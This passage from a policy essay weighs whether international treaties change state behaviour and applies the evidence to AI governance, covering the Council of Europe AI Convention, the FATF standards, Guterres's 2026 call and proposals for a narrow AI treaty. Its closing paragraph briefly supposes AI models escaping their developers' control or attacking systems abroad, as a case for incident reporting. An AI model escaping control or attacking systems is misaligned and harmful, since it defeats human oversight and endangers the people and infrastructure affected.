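The treaty can help most where governments lack knowledge or a common method. Ukraine and Moldova, for instance, can adapt HUDERIA instead of inventing their own assessments. The treaty can help somewhat where regulators are weak, because other Parties could ask a government how many AI specialists its regulators employ, but could not approve the budget to hire more. It can help least where a government knows what the rules require and does not want to be bound by them.

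## Do binding treaties change what states do?

Some binding treaties change what states do, but the legal duty itself seems to matter less than the consequences of ignoring it. Researchers have found consistent effects for treaties on trade and finance, but weak or disputed effects for human rights treaties, the group the AI Convention belongs to. The Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering are non-binding, yet they have changed the law in most countries, partly because banks and investors are wary of countries that don't meet them.

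### Why do states leave an agreement non-binding?

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, accept that a binding promise influences a state more than a non-binding one, other things being equal. They therefore find it puzzling that governments so often negotiate a text at length and then give it no legal force, and they offer four explanations.

States may need only a common standard that none of them gains by abandoning. For example, if the national AI safety institutes agreed on one format for test results, each would have a reason to use it, and a treaty would add little.

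States may also want to limit the losses that violations cause. A state that breaks a treaty harms its own reputation or provokes retaliation, but the other side gains nothing comparable, whereas a company that breaks a contract pays damages to its partner. Governments that expect some violations whatever they sign may prefer a text with milder consequences.

Of the explanations for why states choose one form of agreement over another, uncertainty about the future fits AI best. If states doubt that today's rules will still make sense in five years, they can choose a form that lets a government depart from the rules with few consequences and press the others to update them. But a government can also use that freedom just to escape a rule it dislikes.

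The last explanation is that when courts and international organisations interpret a binding rule, their interpretations can influence every state the rule covers, even states that the interpretations do not bind. The recommendations of the AI Convention's Conference of the Parties could influence states in this way.

Guzman and Meyer doubt that difficult ratification explains much. In a parliamentary system the government usually controls the legislature, authoritarian governments rarely face a real check, and an American president can sometimes avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate. Their doubt is reasonable for agreements that take years to negotiate, but less convincing for the AI summits, which moved too fast even for easy ratification.

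States sometimes follow agreements that don't bind them. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratifying it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also declined to ratify it, yet both countries kept to its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did.

### Legal form, substance and monitoring

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form, its substance (how much it requires states to change), and its provisions for monitoring and penalties. An agreement is either binding or not, but substance and monitoring are matters of degree. Other scholars combine these features. Guzman and Meyer note that the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal also count imprecise obligations as soft law. By that definition, much of the AI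 Convention would be soft law even after it enters into force.

Raustiala's scheme is for agreements between states, so it fits the companies' promises in Seoul only by analogy.

| | Legal form | Substance | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Not binding | Demanding on paper, since a company must not deploy a model it cannot make safe; little new for companies that already had frameworks | No official monitor; outsiders rely mostly on what companies publish |
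| AI Convention | Binding once in force | Little new for the EU; more for a state with few rules on AI | Reports to the other Parties, without penalties |
| Financial Action Task Force standards | Not binding | Demanding: criminal laws, bank supervision, records of who owns companies | Peer inspections and public lists of countries that fall short |

Raustiala argues, and Guzman and Meyer agree, that a non-binding text will often change behaviour more than a treaty, because a state that gives up legal force can ask for more demanding terms in return. The Seoul commitments lend this some support, since they include a promise to withhold an unsafe model and the AI Convention contains nothing as demanding. But several companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, so the more demanding promise may not have had a greater effect on behaviour.

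Compliance also does not prove that a treaty changed what a state did. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could comply without doing anything new. The EU could likewise report that laws it passed for other reasons already meet much of the AI Convention.

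### What did a review of 224 studies find?

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University, led a ten-year review of research on whether treaties work. His team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, he writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be combined statistically. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says the analysis covered 53 treaties.

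Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, whether or not they provided for sanctions. It found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, whereas the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less.

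Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. The researchers counted a treaty as having one if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific sanction or consequence. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This counts against the AI Convention, which relies on complaints, oversight and reporting and gives nobody the power to penalise a Party. Its design is not unusual, though. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos found that only about half of a random sample of treaties registered with the UN had any provision for settling disputes.

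Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". This goes further than their evidence, because a failure to detect an effect does not prove there was none, and they acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies. States that accept sanctions may also be the ones that already intended to comply, in which case the sanctions explain less of their compliance.

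Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification, and studies that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier suggests that much of the effect comes from negotiations, because officials meet, campaigners take part and journalists pay attention. If so, the AI Convention may already have had much of its influence. The pattern may also arise because states that change their law in order to ratify do so beforehand, as Switzerland plans to do. A study that starts at ratification then counts the new law as part of the starting point and finds no change.

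### Do human rights treaties improve human rights?

International lawyers long assumed that almost all states keep almost all their obligations, as the American scholar Louis Henkin put it. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, tested that assumption on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation.

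Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records, but many did not comply. Of the countries with the most recorded acts of genocide, 47% had ratified the Genocide Convention at the time, compared with 50% of those with none. In a later summary, Hathaway wrote that torture was almost as common in countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture as in those that had not. When she allowed for other influences on a country's record, ratification was quite often associated with worse ratings than expected, except in full democracies.

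Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying lets a government show support for human rights without giving up much, which can relieve the pressure to change. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* makes a similar argument about a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify treaties for show and abuses sometimes get worse. But it also found that campaigners can use the legitimacy of human rights to improve how governments behave.

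Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), was more hopeful. Combining statistics with case studies, she found that ratification improves practice on average, mainly because people inside the country use the treaty. It can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers an argument in court, and give campaigners a promise to hold the government to. She found the largest gains in countries between stable democracy and dictatorship, where people have a reason to organise and some freedom to do so. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, in *Justice Lost!* (2007), accept that treaties work best in democracies or where civil society is strong, but warn that treaties may fail with the worst abusers.

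Part of the disagreement is about measurement. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that groups such as Amnesty International had, over the years, begun looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse, so a country could improve and still receive the same score. When he corrected for this, he found that respect for human rights had risen and that ratification of the torture convention was associated with better treatment of prisoners and others at risk. His correction weakens Hathaway's most pessimistic result, but not her finding that many states ratify and then break their promises.

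Simmons's account is the most useful for AI because it matches how people have enforced older treaties. Civil society groups brought the Dutch welfare-fraud case, and a resident of Cardiff challenged the cameras in South Wales. The AI Convention will probably change what governments do the most where such claimants exist and the courts listen to them. A government that faces neither could ratify the convention and change little.

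### Do states join only the treaties they already mean to keep?

Suppose a researcher someday finds that Parties to the AI Convention protect people from biased software better than other states do. The treaty may have caused the difference, or the Parties may have protected people better even before they joined, since a government that already regulates AI has less to fear from ratifying. Researchers call this second possibility selection bias, and it affects every comparison between states that join a treaty and states that don't.

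Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons reported in 2000 that countries which had accepted the article were much less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that countries tended to accept it only once they were ready to comply, and that the effect shrank greatly when she accounted for this. In her view, acceptance mostly showed which states were ready to comply and did little to constrain them.

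Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a real problem but objected to the statistical assumptions behind von Stein's estimate. They also pointed out that a treaty can attract states that are ready to comply and then make it harder for them to stop complying. If they are right, ratifying a treaty could help AI rules survive a change of government.

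Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing states that seemed equally likely to ratify. This will be hard to do for the AI Convention because most of Europe's large economies are in the EU, which passed its AI Act before signing the convention.

### How do the money laundering standards work without a treaty?

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations for governments include making money laundering a crime, supervising banks and finding out who really owns companies. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow them.

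Inspectors from other governments visit each country and rate its laws against all 40 Recommendations. They also judge whether the laws work in practice, such as whether prosecutors win cases and recover money. A country with serious failings usually has about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the Task Force can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what it must fix. The Task Force also keeps a shorter blacklist, which includes Iran and North Korea, and calls on governments to take measures against the countries on it.

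Much of the pressure comes from the market. Banks ask more questions about payments to a listed country or stop doing business there, because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

After inspectors published a critical report on South Africa in October 2021, parliament amended several laws at the end of 2022 to keep the country off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. The Task Force listed South Africa anyway in February 2023 and set 22 tasks, many of them about investigations and prosecutions. The country finished them and left the list in October 2025.

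The standards have changed laws more than results. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still applied them poorly. Some governments have also used the standards as a pretext for restricting charities.

A non-binding text without this pressure can have very little effect. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from places that lack them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports the views of people who worked on the subject in four high-income countries. Both eleven months and four years after the code's adoption, most said it had led to no significant change in policy. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that such agreements need well-funded groups that push for action,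 as well as two things the Task Force has in abundance, incentives that suit the participants and ways to promote compliance or penalise failure.

An AI version of the Financial Action Task Force would need the power to withhold something that countries or companies depend on. Access to advanced chips and cloud computing is the obvious candidate, since a few firms supply most of both. A group of governments could inspect one another's oversight of AI developers and restrict sales to places that fail inspection. But this kind of peer pressure works poorly on powerful countries. Inspectors gave the United States the lowest possible rating on company ownership records in 2016, and the Task Force did not add it to its list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which would be the hardest countries to list.

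Scott and Stephan warn in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that outside coercion, such as sanctions, can crowd out cooperation that states would have kept up on their own. Their evidence comes partly from studies of contracts between individuals, so it may not apply to governments.

### The Secretary-General's call and the UN process

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He also wanted governments to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements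 for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

In the reports of his speech, Guterres did not say that the framework should be a treaty, but the next day he told the Security Council that states should urgently begin negotiating a "legally binding instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act.

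The UN has two new bodies that could help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a common account of the evidence. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or in the hands of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Neither body can impose rules, and the Dialogue was "not intended to forge a treaty", according to GDN Online.

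A year is probably enough to negotiate a non-binding framework, but it would be very short for a broad treaty, since the talks on the AI Convention took almost two years.

### Who wants another AI treaty, and what would it contain?

The proposals differ mainly in how much they would forbid. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to prohibit, with robust enforcement. That deadline is now weeks away, and the Paris Call of November set no common limits on risk.

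The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. The United States and China would lead it. Participants in Barbados asked for a less specific measure, an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley.

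The Trump administration opposes centralised international control of AI and prefers voluntary promises. The industry itself is divided. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead with AI, but executives with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have called for slower development, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A company that fears losing ground to rivals has a reason to want rules that bind them too, though supporting a slowdown does not necessarily mean supporting a treaty.

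### The arguments for and against

Supporters of a treaty say that governments share that fear, and that a treaty can assure them other countries will follow similar rules. A treaty can also help a state defend its regulations. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules before an investment tribunal, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was crucial to Uruguay's defence, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Uruguay won in 2016. A small country that restricted a foreign AI company might need similar help.

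Opponents reply that AI changes too fast for binding rules. Hoxtell reports that when the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants in 2021, some, particularly from companies and technical communities, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some thought self-regulation could replace binding rules. The objection is strong against numerical limits in a treaty, such as a cap on the number of operations used in training, because developers keep learning to do more with less computing. It is weaker against a framework treaty with technical rules in a separate protocol. States agreed on the Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. But protocols can also be slow. The tobacco treaty's protocol on illicit trade was adopted in 2012 and entered into force in 2018.

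Verification is harder to solve. Inspectors can count missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them the right to visit chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. AI falls between the two, because training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide, but a finished model can be copied and run in many places. An inspector who sees only the hardware also can't tell what a model was trained to do. A treaty could therefore police large training runs more reliably than the use of models.

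Critics also ask what a treaty could achieve if the United States or China stayed out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join, and every UN member state has now ratified it. An AI treaty could similarly limit outsiders' access to its members' chips and markets. This would be less effective against the United States, whose companies design the most advanced chips.

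Trying to include every country risks diluting a treaty. The EU accepted weaker wording in the AI Convention to attract signatories, but China was still absent. Hoffman's team found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects. A limit on frontier models agreed between the United States and China might do more than a UN text signed by 193 countries, but other countries would have no say in rules that affect them.

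The evidence on treaties favours a narrow agreement over another broad statement of principles, and Guterres's request for information about incidents would be a realistic place to start. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could affect their neighbours, and it entered into force a month later. A similar AI treaty could require governments to warn one another when a model escapes its developer's control or attacks systems abroad. Governments can only warn others about incidents they know of, so each would need a domestic law that requires developers to report them. The EU and California already have such laws in part.
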